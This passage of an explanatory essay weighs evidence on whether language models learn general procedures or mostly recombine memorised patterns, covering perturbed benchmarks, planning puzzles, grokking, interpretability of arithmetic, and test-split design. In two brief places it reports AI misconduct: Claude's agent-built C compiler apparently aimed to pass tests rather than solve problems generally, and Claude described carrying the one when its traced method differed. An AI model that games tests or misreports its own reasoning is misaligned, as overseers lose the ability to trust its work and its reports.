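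Mynavi News' *生成AIはなぜ単純な質問を間違えるのか* (2026) quotes the Japanese edition of the book, by Chollet and Matthew Watson, as claiming that a model's ability to solve a problem depends entirely on the problem's familiarity and not at all on its complexity. In one of their examples, ChatGPT answered for some months after its release that ten kilos of steel and one kilo of feathers weigh the same. The web has many copies of the trick question in which both weigh one kilo. In their other example, Alice has $N$ brothers and $M$ sisters, and the question is how many sisters each brother has. The answer is $M+1$, since Alice is one of them. Models usually got this right for numbers that are common online, such as $N=3$ and $M=2$, but easily went wrong with others.

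Subbarao Kambhampati, who studies automated planning at Arizona State University, calls what the models do "approximate retrieval" in *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?* (2024). The retrieval is approximate because a language model, unlike a database, puts together a likely text word by word and may not reproduce even a memorised one exactly. His group tested this with Blocksworld, a classic planning problem about stacking blocks in a given order. GPT-4 solved about a third of the problems. When the researchers replaced the names of the actions and objects with unrelated words, without changing the logic, GPT-4 solved almost none.

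*Line Goes Up?* (Fodor, 2025) argues that high benchmark scores don't refute this view, because developers aim at the benchmarks and the scores rise faster than the abilities they are supposed to measure. Fodor cites a science benchmark on which GPT-4 got 65% of the published physics questions right but only 26% of newly generated ones. He also doubts scores on problems that really are new, because a model could use some complicated rule of thumb to solve a mathematics problem that may demand insight from a person, just as chess programs play well without general intelligence. That is possible, but it is hard to see what answers could then count in a model's favour, so the evidence would have to come from its failures.

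All of them concede that recombination is useful. Howard says a model types perhaps 90% of his new code. He adds that the training data are so large, and the ways of interpolating between them so numerous, that nobody yet knows the limits. Chollet calls the interpolating curve "tremendously useful" for automating known tasks, and Kambhampati recommends using language models to propose plans that a separate program checks.

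Chollet has also modified his view. In December 2024, he wrote that OpenAI's reasoning model o3 could adapt to novel tasks in a way that earlier GPT models could not. According to The Decoder, he thinks 2024 brought a shift to "test-time adaptation", in which a system modifies itself while working on a new problem. But he kept his older explanation when he told Fast Company Middle East that models struggled with the unfamiliar video games of the ARC-AGI-3 test because they were "reliant on memorization and retrieval". If that was the reason, it no longer holds back the best model. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* found in September 2026 that Astra used fewer actions than the median tested human on 96% of levels.

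### Claude's C compiler

Howard's main example of how far interpolation can reach is a compiler, a program that translates code written by people into instructions for a processor. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini describes setting 16 copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 to write one for the C language. They produced 100,000 lines of code in the programming language Rust over two weeks, at a cost of just under $20,000. The compiler can build a working version of the Linux operating system and passes 99% of the tests in most standard compiler test suites.

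Carlini calls this a "clean-room" implementation because Claude had no internet access while it worked. Howard thinks the term reflects a misunderstanding of how language models work. The training data contained many copies of the code of LLVM, the most widely used foundation for compilers, and of compilers built on it. He therefore considers rewriting such a program in Rust "a style transfer problem", like retelling a known story in another author's voice. He points out that Claude's compiler reproduces design choices that nobody else had made and that LLVM's creator, Chris Lattner, now considers mistakes.

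Lattner (2026), in *The Claude C Compiler*, largely agrees about what Claude did. He thinks it effectively translated large parts of LLVM and of GCC, another established compiler, and he sees nothing novel in the result. But he finds it "ridiculous" to criticise Claude for learning from earlier work, since he also learned from GCC when he built a compiler.

Howard goes too far in saying that translation is all that happened. Getting 100,000 lines of code to work together in a new language is a skill in its own right, even if every idea in them is old. Carlini had given the same project to earlier Claude models. Opus 4.5 wrote a compiler that passed large test suites but couldn't compile any large real project, and the models before it barely produced a functional one. The code of LLVM and GCC had been public for years before any of these models existed, so its availability doesn't explain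 why only the latest model could build Linux.

Some of that skill was Carlini's, though. He designed most of the tests and feedback, and when the 16 agents kept getting stuck on the same bug in Linux, he had GCC compile most of the files so that each agent could find errors in a different part. The project also showed signs of the weakness that reductionists would expect. New features often broke old ones, and Lattner thinks that Claude aimed to pass tests rather than find general solutions, and that the compiler therefore won't work well far beyond its test suite.

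If "in-distribution" means that something can be built from known parts, the compiler is in-distribution and Howard can fairly call it interpolation. But interpolation then includes a project that Carlini says would have cost him far more than $20,000 to build himself. Howard is pessimistic about design. *Highlights from the MLST podcast with Jeremy Howard* (Nick R.J., 2026) quotes him as saying that models are very bad at software engineering, as distinct from writing code, and that this may always be true, because engineers often have to build what nobody has built before.

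### Familiar tasks with one rule changed

A compiler is a familiar kind of program, so Claude's success in writing one can't show whether it has general methods. Reductionists therefore look at slightly changed versions of familiar tasks. They argue that models do well on the usual version of a task and much worse on a version that the same method would solve. Since a model that had the method would solve both, reductionists conclude that these models lack it and succeed on the usual version because of something tied to its form. The argument holds only if the changed version isn't harder in some other way.

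Zhaofeng Wu and colleagues (2023) made such comparisons in *Reasoning or Reciting?* by taking 11 tasks that models such as GPT-4 did well on and changing an assumption in each. For example, 27 + 62 is 89 in ordinary arithmetic but 100 in base 9, where one carries at nine instead of ten. The method of adding column by column and carrying is the same in both. They also included simple checks of whether a model had understood the new assumption, so that they could distinguish misunderstanding it from failing to apply it.

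Models did consistently worse on the changed versions. When asked whether a chess opening was legal after some of the pieces had swapped starting positions, they did no better than chance, according to MIT's *Reasoning skills of large language models are often overestimated* (2024). The article concludes that the models lack a generalisable ability to add. Wu and colleagues found that performance on the changed tasks was often well above zero, and concluded more cautiously that the models had abstract skills to some extent but often relied on narrow procedures as well. GPT-4 also tended to do better in bases 8 and 16, which programmers use, than in bases 9 and 11, which almost nobody uses, as we would expect if the reliability of the skill depended on practice.

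One reply is that people also do worse in base 9. Most adults would be slow at first and would sometimes carry at ten out of habit. MIT's article says that chess players should still manage the changed positions "given enough time", but that is an expectation, and a fair comparison should test people under similar conditions. It should also give models time to think, and the models of 2023 had not had the reinforcement learning that trains current models to work through problems at length.

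### New numbers and irrelevant details

Changing the base of arithmetic may make a problem harder, but changing a name from "Sophie" to "Maria" or a number from 31 to 47 should make little or no difference. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple (2024) turned 100 questions from GSM8K, a well-known set of grade-school word problems, into templates with blanks for names and numbers, and filled in each template 50 times. Most of the models they tested did worse on the new versions than on the originals. Fodor puts the drops at 1 to 9 percentage points and takes them as a sign that models had overfitted to the published questions.

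*Towards More Rigorous Evaluations of Language Models* (Desi Ivanova and colleagues, 2025) disputed the statistics. With only 100 questions, the score of a model that is right 85% of the time has a standard error of 3.6 points, so many of the falls could be due to chance. The numbers in the new questions were also often larger than in the originals, which makes the arithmetic harder. Nearly every model got worse, but that doesn't rule out chance, because they all faced the same 100 original questions. If those happened to be easy, every model's original score would be too high.

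Accuracy fell much further in another part of the study, where the researchers added remarks that seem relevant but don't affect the answer. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. He has 190 kiwis, since the smaller ones still count, but several models subtracted them. Such remarks cut accuracy by up to 65 percentage points, and by 17 points for o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model.

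This is better evidence for the reductionists, since the arithmetic is no harder and the fall is too large to be chance. But children make a similar mistake. Around 1980, researchers in Grenoble told primary-school pupils that there were 26 sheep and 10 goats on a boat and asked for the captain's age. Of 97 pupils, 76 worked out an answer from the numbers. School problems seldom contain useless information, so pupils learn to use everything they are given. Those children could add, but they had learned a bad rule about when to do so. The models may have the same fault, which is different from being unable to do the arithmetic.

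### Models whose training data are known

Some researchers train small models on data they generate themselves, so that they know exactly what the models have seen. Fodor describes an experiment that tested BERT, an early language model, on logical deduction problems. BERT was almost perfect on test problems generated in the same way as its training problems. Its accuracy fell on problems generated by a slightly different procedure, and was close to chance on the harder ones, even though both procedures drew on the same set of possible problems. BERT had learned to use statistical quirks of the training sample.

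Chengshuai Zhao and colleagues (2025) applied this approach to chain of thought, in which a model writes out its reasoning before it answers. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, they trained small models from scratch to apply two operations to strings of letters. One replaces each letter with the letter 13 places later in the alphabet, so that APPLE becomes NCCYR. The other moves the last letter to the front, so that APPLE becomes EAPPL. Each task applies two operations in a row, with the intermediate string written out.

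Two operations can form four such pairs. The model was right every time on pairs from the training data. When the researchers trained it on three of the pairs and tested it on the fourth, it was right about once in 10,000 attempts, although it had seen both operations. It failed in similar ways on strings of a new length. A small amount of training on the new kind of task fixed these failures, which the researchers took as a sign that the model was extending what it had memorised rather than learning to reason.

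This is the clearest case of a missing procedure, because the researchers controlled everything the model saw, but it may not tell us much about large models. The software engineer Sean Goedecke objected in *Is chain-of-thought AI reasoning a mirage?* (2025) that the main model was tiny, with four layers, and that reasoning may only appear in much larger models that can use language. The training data also included only three examples of how to combine two operations, which gave the model little reason to infer that operations can be combined freely. A model trained on much of the internet has seen thousands of operations in a vast number of combinations.

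Fodor gives evidence from larger models that written reasoning can be unrelated to the answer. In one experiment, researchers inserted a mistake near the start of a model's reasoning, and on seven of eight tasks the answer stayed the same more than 60% of the time. In another, a model trained to reason in writing got 95% of arithmetic problems right, and 94% with meaningless filler in place of the reasoning. So we can't infer a model's method from the steps it writes down, though it may still have one. It could have detected the inserted mistake and disregarded it, or computed the answer without writing anything.

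### Longer puzzles

In *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Parshin Shojaee and colleagues at Apple tested reasoning models on puzzles whose size they could increase one step at a time. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, never putting a larger disc on a smaller one. The shortest solution for $N$ discs takes $2^N - 1$ moves, which is 31 moves for five discs and 1,023 for ten. The models had to list every move.

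Reasoning models did no better than ordinary ones on small puzzles and did better on medium ones, but both kinds failed completely beyond a certain size. Near that point, the reasoning models began to write less, although they had room for more. Giving them the algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi barely helped. Claude 3.7 Sonnet could usually solve the 31-move Tower of Hanoi, but failed at an 11-move puzzle about getting three pairs of people across a river in a boat for two. Shojaee and colleagues suggested that this was because the river puzzle was rarer in the training data.

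Alex Lawsen replied in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), which he wrote partly as a joke and with an AI model as co-author. He argued that the experiment had mistaken a limit on output length for a failure to reason. A full list of moves for the largest towers would not fit within the models' output limits, but models could write a short program that prints the moves. He also pointed out that some of the river puzzles, those with six or more pairs and a boat for three, had no solution under the rules, and that the study had counted these cases as failures.

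These objections are correct, but they don't account for all the failures. If a move takes about ten tokens, the solution for ten discs takes about 10,000 tokens, well under the 64,000 that Claude was allowed. In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Iñaki Dellibarda Varela and colleagues (2025) reran two of the puzzles. They had models solve the Tower of Hanoi a few moves at a time, which removes the output limit, and the models still began to fail at around eight discs. On solvable river puzzles, they report success with more than 100 pairs. These puzzles are easier than their size suggests, because so many pairs can only cross if the boat holds at least four people, and then a simple routine of ferrying people back and forth is enough.

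The failure on the three-pair puzzle still needs explaining, since that puzzle does have a solution. Rarity is a doubtful explanation, because with a boat for two this is the old puzzle of the jealous husbands, which has been in print for centuries. The study retold it with actors and their agents, and perhaps the model didn't recognise it in the new wording, as Kambhampati would expect. Or the puzzle may just be harder to solve than the Tower of Hanoi, where a fixed recipe gives every move.

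### A missing procedure or an unreliable one

Someone who knows how to multiply will still get some long multiplications wrong. Similarly, a model that gets a variant wrong may have a general procedure but have made a mistake in carrying it out. To tell whether it has one, researchers have to look at the pattern of its errors.

Suppose that a model knows the procedure for the Tower of Hanoi but gets each move right only with probability $p$, independently of the others. The chance that it completes all $n$ moves is

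$$P(n) = p^n$$

With $p = 0.99$, it solves the puzzle 73% of the time with five discs, 28% with seven, 8% with eight and about once in 30,000 attempts with ten. On a graph, this would look like a sudden collapse, although the model is as good at the thousandth move as at the first. Elliot Meyerson and colleagues (2025) showed in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* how much reliability matters. They asked a small OpenAI model for one move at a time, told it the rule for choosing the move, and took a vote among repeated answers. It completed the 1,048,575 moves for 20 discs without a mistake. (As the rule was in the prompt, this shows that the model could follow a procedure, not that it had learned one for itself.)

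The same formula doesn't explain the failures on the river puzzle, because a model that gets 99% of moves right should complete 11 of them about 90% of the time. It also doesn't explain why the small models were almost always wrong about the fourth pair of operations. In both cases, the models more plausibly had no suitable procedure or didn't use it.

Kambhampati's disguised Blocksworld separates the two possibilities better than most tests, because a model that only retrieves familiar plans should solve almost none of the disguised problems. GPT-4 solved almost none. In his group's 2024 tests, o1-preview solved 97.8% of the ordinary problems and 52.8% of the disguised ones, so it did not depend entirely on the familiar names. *The 2025 Planning Performance of Frontier Large Language Models*, by Augusto Corrêa and colleagues, used other planning problems and found that disguising them still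 made GPT-5 and competing models perform worse, but by less than earlier studies had reported.

The strong reductionist claim, that language models have no general procedures at all, therefore doesn't follow from these experiments and fits the later ones badly. A weaker claim survives, that models apply their procedures less reliably to unfamiliar material. *Embers of Autoregression* (2023) supports it by showing that models are less accurate on tasks whose correct answers are improbable as text. The weaker claim is still worrying for many purposes, because a model that can add, but does so correctly only when an invoice has the usual layout, can't be relied on to do accounts.

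Better scores on variants don't refute the weaker claim either. Apple has published its templates, so any developer can generate unlimited word problems with new names and useless details, and train on them. A 2026 model that ignores the small kiwis may have learned to judge what is relevant, or it may have seen many such problems, which amounts to soft contamination. To tell which is true, researchers need variants that the developers could not have anticipated, or a way to find out what the model computes when it answers.

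## The optimist case: models learn procedures that work beyond their data

Optimists agree that language models match patterns and memorise a great deal, but they reject the claim that models are just pattern matchers, or just autocomplete, because it implies that models have learned no general rules. Training a model to predict text doesn't rule out its learning such rules. A model can get better at predicting what comes after "48,213 + 36,594 =" by memorising sums or by learning to add. There are 8.1 billion sums of two five-digit numbers, so a model with limited capacity will get more of them right if it learns to add. The strongest version of the optimist claim is that models trained on varied text tend to learn general procedures, because these take the least capacity to predict it, and that models therefore learn more of them with more training.

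### Failed predictions and lookup tables

One argument for this view is that models can now do many tasks once declared out of reach. In *Making AI Meaningful Again* (2021), Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith wrote that deep neural networks could not work out what "it" refers to in "The cat caught the mouse because it was slow" and in the same sentence ending in "quick", since this takes knowledge about catching and speed. By early 2023, ChatGPT could explain an almost identical pair of sentences. Similarly, o1-preview solved about half of the disguised Blocksworld problems that had defeated GPT-4.

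This record is evidence against arguments that models must fail because of some principle, such as that text prediction can never yield knowledge of the world. But it doesn't show why the models improved, since the training data may have come to include the tasks they solved. People are also more likely to remember a bold prediction that failed than a dull one that came true.

A more abstract argument is that any system other than a lookup table must extrapolate to some extent. A lookup table can answer only questions whose answers it has stored. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{94}$ possible 20-token prompts, so no model can store an answer to each, and most long prompts that people type are new. Models answer many of these new prompts well, so they must be doing more than looking answers up.

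Models can respond to new prompts, and few reductionists would deny it. A program that finds the most similar stored question and copies its answer can do this too. A parabola fitted to half a sine wave also gives an answer everywhere, but it is badly wrong beyond the data. People disagree about how far from the data a model's answers stay right, which depends on what the model computes.

### How a small network learns to add

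If a network is small enough, researchers can examine its internal workings to see whether it has learned a general procedure. The best-known case is modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock. With a modulus of 113, the numbers run from 0 to 112 and then start again, so 100 + 50 is 37.

In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to fill in tables of such operations. They trained each network on part of a table and tested it on the rest. Each number was represented by an arbitrary symbol, so the input did not show that 5 comes after 4. A network trained on half of the modular division table got almost all of its training examples right within 1,000 steps, but took close to a million to do as well on the unseen ones. The researchers called this late improvement "grokking".

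In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out what such a network computes. They trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of the 12,769 pairs of numbers from 0 to 112, which left almost 9,000 for testing. The transformer's accuracy on the unseen pairs rose to nearly 100% after about 10,000 passes through the training set.

The network begins by turning each number into a position on a circle. For a number $a$ it computes

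$$\cos(w_k a),\quad \sin(w_k a), \qquad w_k = \frac{2\pi k}{113}$$

With $k=1$, this is a clock face with 113 hours, and $a$ is the hour the hand points to. With $k=14$, the hand moves 14 hours each time $a$ increases by 1. The network used five such clocks, with $k$ = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

Next, it adds the two angles by means of identities from school trigonometry. With $u$ for the angle $w_k a$ and $v$ for the angle $w_k b$, these are

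$$\cos(u+v) = \cos u\,\cos v - \sin u\,\sin v$$

$$\sin(u+v) = \sin u\,\cos v + \cos u\,\sin v$$

Turning the hand by 100 hours and then by 50 takes it once round the clock and on to 37. A full turn brings the hand back to where it started, so the network needs no separate rule for starting again at 0.

Finally, it gives every possible answer $c$ a score, roughly

$$\sum_k \cos(w_k(a+b-c))$$

and picks the highest. Each cosine is 1 for the right answer. A single clock would be a poor guide, because some wrong answer would score 0.998. But the near misses differ from clock to clock, so adding the scores separates them. If all five clocks have equal weight, the right answer scores 5 and the best wrong one about 2.6.

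Nanda and colleagues tested this account by deleting parts of the computation. When they kept only the components of the output at the five frequencies, the network did slightly better. When they removed the directions in which it represents the sines and cosines, it did worse than random guessing.

They also found that grokking is less sudden than it looks. The network memorised its training pairs in the first 1,400 passes, then gradually built the clock procedure over the next 8,000. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), which summarises the experiment, says that noise from the memorised answers meanwhile interfered with the general procedure. Training included weight decay, a standard penalty on large parameters, which favoured the clock procedure because it needs smaller parameters than memorising does. Weight decay eventually removed the memorised answers, and accuracy on unseen pairs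 jumped. Without weight decay or something similar, the networks never generalised.

Later work has extended the result. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) found that a transformer learns modular multiplication by turning it into addition, much as a slide rule does. With a modulus of 7, every number from 1 to 6 is a power of 3. Since 2 is $3^2$ and 6 is $3^3$, they can be multiplied by adding the exponents, which gives $3^5$, or 5. (In ordinary arithmetic, 2 times 6 is 12, which leaves 5 after subtracting 7.) *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) found a similar use of trigonometry in an image generator that learned to add from pictures of numbers.

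These experiments refute the claim that training can only teach a network to blend stored examples. Howard's curve-fitting argument relied on the learner picking something like the parabola, but in these experiments the network found the sine waves.

These results are much weaker evidence about inputs unlike the training data. The test pairs were a random sample from the same table, and each number occurred in about 68 of the training examples, so the test was ID by most definitions. The network also can't go beyond the table, as it has no symbol for 113. Networks don't always find a rule, either. For the operation $x^3 + xy^2 + y$ with a modulus of 97, Power and colleagues saw no generalisation even when they trained on 95% of the table, and concluded that the network had in effect just memorised it. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025)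 notes that even for plain modular addition, different training settings can produce different mechanisms. These networks also see one small table thousands of times, whereas a language model has to learn arithmetic from examples scattered through a huge amount of other text.

### How Claude adds

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traces computations inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic. When Claude adds 36 and 59 without writing out any steps, it follows two paths at once. One estimates the sum, and the other works out the last digit with components that behave like entries in a table. For instance, one component responds to a number ending in 6 together with a number ending in 9, and favours answers ending in 5. Combining an estimate of about 92 with a last digit of 5 gives 95. A review of the paper describes this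 as learned heuristics rather than a standard algorithm, and likens it to memorising multiplication tables.

The lookup table that reductionists can point to has a hundred entries, one for each pair of last digits, so Claude doesn't need to store the fact that 36 + 59 is 95. Claude also used this procedure in text that doesn't look like arithmetic. Lindsey and colleagues found the same components active in, for example, a reference list where the year of a journal volume follows from the year the journal began.

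That procedure only works over a limited range, though. Knowing the last digit narrows the sum to numbers that are ten apart, so the estimate has to be within about 5 of the right answer. This is feasible for two-digit numbers, but for thirty-digit numbers an estimate that precise would take nearly the whole calculation. Column addition has no such limit, and Claude can use it by writing out the steps. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* reports that Claude also describes carrying the one when asked how it got its answer, although the tracing found a different method. The evidence therefore supports the optimists' claim that models do more than retrieve whole answers, but also the reductionists' claim that procedures have limited reach when the model doesn't write out the steps.

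A model can use procedures like these for more than one task. In *Increasing Trust in Language Models through the Reuse of Verified Circuits*, Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024) trained a small transformer to add six-digit numbers, worked out its algorithm and copied the relevant parts into a larger model. They then trained the larger model mostly on subtraction, and it used the copied parts for both addition and subtraction. However, the larger model did not have to learn the addition procedure itself, because the researchers had supplied it.

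### Facts that no document states

If models only retrieve what they have read, they shouldn't be able to state a fact that appears in none of their training documents. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) tested this by further training GPT-3.5 on distances between known cities and a place called "City 50337", such as 16,900 km to Sydney. City 50337 was Paris, but no example said so, and every known city was at least 2,000 km away. The researchers did the same for São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos, with about 5,000 examples for each city and some random error in the distances.

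They then asked the model which city each number stood for, without letting it write out any reasoning. It named the right city 56% of the time on average. It also gave the correct local food an average probability of 57% when the alternatives came from neighbouring countries. No single distance identifies Paris, so the model must have combined many distances during training.

In another task, the model was trained on inputs and outputs of 19 functions, such as $x+14$, one pair at a time. Each function was named with a random string of letters. After training, the model could often write a function's definition in code, and could work backwards from an output to the input. This also worked for functions such as $x+883$, which are unlikely to be common online. Putting up to 200 of the training examples in the prompt worked less well than training on them, which makes it doubtful that the model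 was recalling examples and working out the function from them when asked.

A sceptic would probably be right to say that GPT-3.5 already knew where Paris was, what people eat there and how far it is from Sydney, and that training only had to connect a new name to an existing concept. This explains why the model could answer questions about food after training only on distances. But the model still had to infer the right concept from thousands of indirect clues rather than retrieve it from a document.

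The ability was also unreliable. The model struggled with more complicated functions and did poorly when the data came from a mixture of two unnamed functions. It predicted distances under 2,000 km less accurately than longer ones, although it could often identify the city. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks given to both models.

Owain Evans, one of the study's authors, had described more serious failures in a talk, *Out of Context Reasoning in LLMs*. His group trained models on statements such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". The models could then identify Daphne Barrington, but could not name the film's director. Models from 330 million to 175 billion parameters gave her name no higher probability than a random name from the data. In another experiment, one document stated that a company had made a chatbot called Pangolin, and another that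 Pangolin answers in German. Models learned to answer as the company's chatbot would only after training on about 300 paraphrases of such facts, and even then did much worse than when they needed only one fact.

None of these tests let the model reason in writing. A model allowed to do so could first recall who directed what and then reverse it, if it thought of the right name. So the failures show that training doesn't automatically teach a model the consequences of the text it was trained on, even when they are obvious to a person. The model may have succeeded with City 50337 because thousands of clues all pointed to one familiar answer.

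### Procedures in the training data

Another way to tell retrieval from reasoning is to find out which training documents a model's answer depends on. Google researchers tried a simple version of this in 2022 with Minerva, a language model trained further on technical text, which solved about half the problems in a collection of competition mathematics. They took 100 problems it did best on and found no trace of them in the training data. Minerva also did no worse when they changed the wording or the numbers. However, a search for copies can miss problems that have the same meaning but different wording.

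Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, used influence functions, which estimate how an answer would change if a given document had counted for more in training. The direct way would be to retrain the model for each document, which nobody can afford. The approximation is

$$\mathcal{I}_f(x) = -\nabla_\theta f(\theta^*)^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta L(x,\theta^*)$$

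where $\theta^*$ stands for the model's parameters. The last factor gives the direction in which document $x$ pushes the parameters, the first gives the effect of such a push on the answer's score $f$, and $H$ corrects for the curvature of the loss.

They applied this to two models from the company Cohere, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters, and ranked 5 million pretraining documents by their influence on each answer. They gave each model 40 factual questions, such as which mountain is the tallest, and 40 reasoning questions about simple arithmetic, the slope of a line through two points, or linear equations.

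For the smaller model, the answer appeared among the 500 most influential documents for 55% of the factual questions and 7.4% of the reasoning questions. For the larger model, the figures were 30% and zero. For 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, lower-ranked documents in the sample contained the result of some step, so the low reasoning figures weren't due to answers missing from the sample. The highly ranked documents often contained a method. Documents showing how to calculate a slope, in code or in mathematics, were in the top 100 for 16 of the 20 slope questions with the smaller model and for all 20 with the larger one. A document that influenced the answer to one slope question also tended to influence the others, even when the numbers differed.

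Ruis and her co-authors point out a rival explanation, which is that the documents most important for reasoning may have been too rare to appear in their small sample of the training data. They consider this unlikely because the influential documents they found were plainly relevant, and a model would hardly need rare documents to multiply small numbers. They also left out the data from later training, and they don't claim that reasoning is never brittle.

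The finding supports a modest version of the optimist case. The models applied a method to new numbers, but the method was in their training data. Nothing in the study suggests that they could have found the slope formula without seeing it. The influence of training documents carried over between questions of the same type, but mostly not between types.

Some experiments change the training data instead of estimating its influence. *Procedural Pretraining* (2026) first trained language models on abstract data generated by simple algorithms, and found that this improved their later training on ordinary text, code and mathematics. Such data contain no facts about the world, so the benefit must come from something more general. The benefit may still be fairly specific, because *Transformers Pretrained on Procedural Data Contain Modular Structures for Algorithmic Reasoning* (2025) found that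 particular kinds of data improved particular skills.

### Learning from examples in the prompt

Language models can also pick up a task from a few examples in the prompt, with no change to their parameters, which is called in-context learning. Given "cat: chat, dog: chien, bread:", a model will probably answer "pain". To optimists, this suggests that models can adapt to tasks that were not in their training data. But the model may merely be using the examples to identify a familiar task, in this case translation into French.

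Qixun Wang, Yifei Wang and colleagues compared the two explanations in *Can In-Context Learning Really Generalize to Out-of-Distribution Tasks?* (ICLR 2025). They trained a GPT-2 model from scratch to predict the outputs of linear functions from examples in the prompt. It could do this for linear functions it had never seen. When the examples came from a quadratic function, its predictions were about as poor as those of an ordinary linear fit to the same examples. A model trained on several families of functions performed about as well as the best of the models trained on a single family.

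They explain this with a simplified mathematical model, in which a prediction is a weighted mix of tasks from pretraining. Let $\pi_\alpha$ and $\pi_\beta$ be the weights of two such tasks before the model sees the prompt, and $\tilde\pi_\alpha$ and $\tilde\pi_\beta$ the weights afterwards. Then

$$\frac{\tilde\pi_\alpha}{\tilde\pi_\beta} = \frac{\pi_\alpha}{\pi_\beta}\,\exp(\Psi_\mu + \Psi_w)$$

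Here $\Psi_\mu$ is positive if the inputs in the prompt look more like those of task $\alpha$ than those of task $\beta$, and $\Psi_w$ is positive if the rule for $\alpha$ fits the examples better. If the two terms add up to 3, the weight of $\alpha$ relative to $\beta$ grows twentyfold. If neither task fits, the model still settles on the closer of the two.

Larger models showed a similar tendency. The researchers gave Llama-3-8B, an open model from Meta, prompts in which the right response was the correct answer spelled backwards. It was more likely to spell the question word backwards, a simpler and more common exercise. They also had Llama sort words into ten classes by a random rule applied to the lists of numbers that represent the words inside the model. Its accuracy stayed close to the 10% expected from guessing, even with many examples. It did much better when it only had to find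 a repeated item and copy what came after it. A GPT-2 model trained on the sorting task learned it, so the task wasn't impossible.

However, the task is strange, and no person could do it from the words alone. Selecting a known function can also be more powerful than it sounds. There are infinitely many linear functions of 20 variables, and the small model could fit ones that were not in its training data, so it had a general procedure for linear functions but not for quadratic ones. A model trained on the internet has a much larger set of functions available, and nobody knows its limits. *Understanding the Generalization of In-Context Learning in Transformers* (2025) likewise found that models generalised well within a type of problem but not from one type to another, although training on a more varied mix of tasks helped with unseen ones.

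### From some procedures to general reasoning

A few clear examples are enough to refute the strong reductionist claim, but no number of examples like these would establish the much broader claim that frontier models reason generally. The clearest examples come from tiny networks, and Nanda and colleagues note that their analysis took a lot of manual work and was specific to small networks on one task. The procedures found in the larger models were for simple arithmetic or school algebra.

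A model could also have most of the procedures it needs and still fail at most long tasks, because gaps compound just as mistakes do in the Tower of Hanoi. If a task requires 20 different procedures and the model has each with an independent probability of 0.95, the chance that it has all 20 is 36%. If further training raises the 0.95 to 0.99, that chance rises to 82%. If gaps compound this way, a modest gain in general skills can let a model do many new tasks at once, as optimists argue, but a capable model can still fail on something a person finds easy, as reductionists argue. Repeating the attempt and taking a vote fixes careless mistakes but can't supply a missing procedure.

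People who lack a procedure for solving a problem sometimes invent one. A model that reasons in writing might do the same by combining familiar steps in a new way and checking the result. The experiments on in-context learning provide little evidence about this, because the models had to answer without writing anything first. Better evidence would come from models solving problems for which their training data supplied no method, and some recent problems in research mathematics may qualify. It could also come from training a model on one kind of task and finding that it improves at others.

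## How the choice of test split changes the result

The small network that learned modular addition succeeded on pairs of numbers held out at random, but the small model that learned operations on strings of letters failed on a type of task that was entirely absent from its training data. Part of this difference is due to the split, the rule for dividing data between training and testing. A claim that a model generalises is therefore incomplete without a description of the split.

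### What each kind of split can show

Suppose a researcher has 20 tissue images from each of 100 patients and puts a random 80% of the images in the training set. For any test image, the chance that none of the same patient's other 19 images are in the training set is about $0.2^{19}$, or one in 19 trillion. A high score on this random split suggests that the model works on new images from the same patients, but it doesn't show that the model works for new patients, because the model may have learned what each patient's tissue looks like.

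To test a model on new patients, researchers split the data by group or source, putting all the images from one patient or hospital in either the training set or the test set. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) uses several datasets split this way. In one, models detect tumours in tissue from a hospital that supplied no training images and may stain its slides differently. In another, they identify animals in photos from camera traps not used in training, with different angles and backgrounds. How widely the results apply depends on the number of sources tested. Ten thousand images from one new hospital give a precise estimate of accuracy there, but accuracy at another hospital may be quite different.

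A split by date puts older data in the training set and newer data in the test set, which supports a claim about the near future if the world keeps changing at a similar pace. Miller and colleagues trained on satellite images from 2002 to 2013 and tested on images from 2016 to 2018. Evaluators test language models on questions written after the developer stopped collecting training data. The training data then can't contain copies of the questions, but it can contain very similar ones, since a school exam from 2026 may differ from the 2025 one only in its numbers.

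Researchers can also split by length or by combination. The training data contain all the parts of a task, and the test contains longer examples or new arrangements of those parts. A good score supports the claim that the model has learned a rule for combining the parts, but a bad score is harder to interpret because several rules may fit the training data.

The owner of a private test set doesn't publish its questions, as with some of the ARC-AGI puzzles. This makes it less likely that a score comes from copied answers or repeated tuning on the test. But private questions can still be in-distribution, as a secret set of ordinary school word problems would be for a model trained on millions of similar ones.

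Outsiders testing a commercial language model can write new questions and keep them private, but they can't make a true split by group, length or combination because only the developer controls the training data. Most of the clean comparisons therefore come from smaller models or from other fields.

### SCAN: one dataset, three splits

In *Generalization without Systematicity*, Lake and Baroni (2017) created SCAN, a set of 20,910 commands, each paired with the actions that carry it out. For example, "jump left" means turning left and then jumping. A small grammar generates all the commands from 13 words. They tried 180 designs of recurrent network, a type that reads text one word at a time and was standard before transformers. They trained each design from scratch for every split, and focused on the design that did best overall.

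When trained on a random 80% of the commands, that design got 99.7% of the rest right. When trained on 4%, or about 840 commands, it still got roughly 93% right, but with 1% it got only about 5% right.

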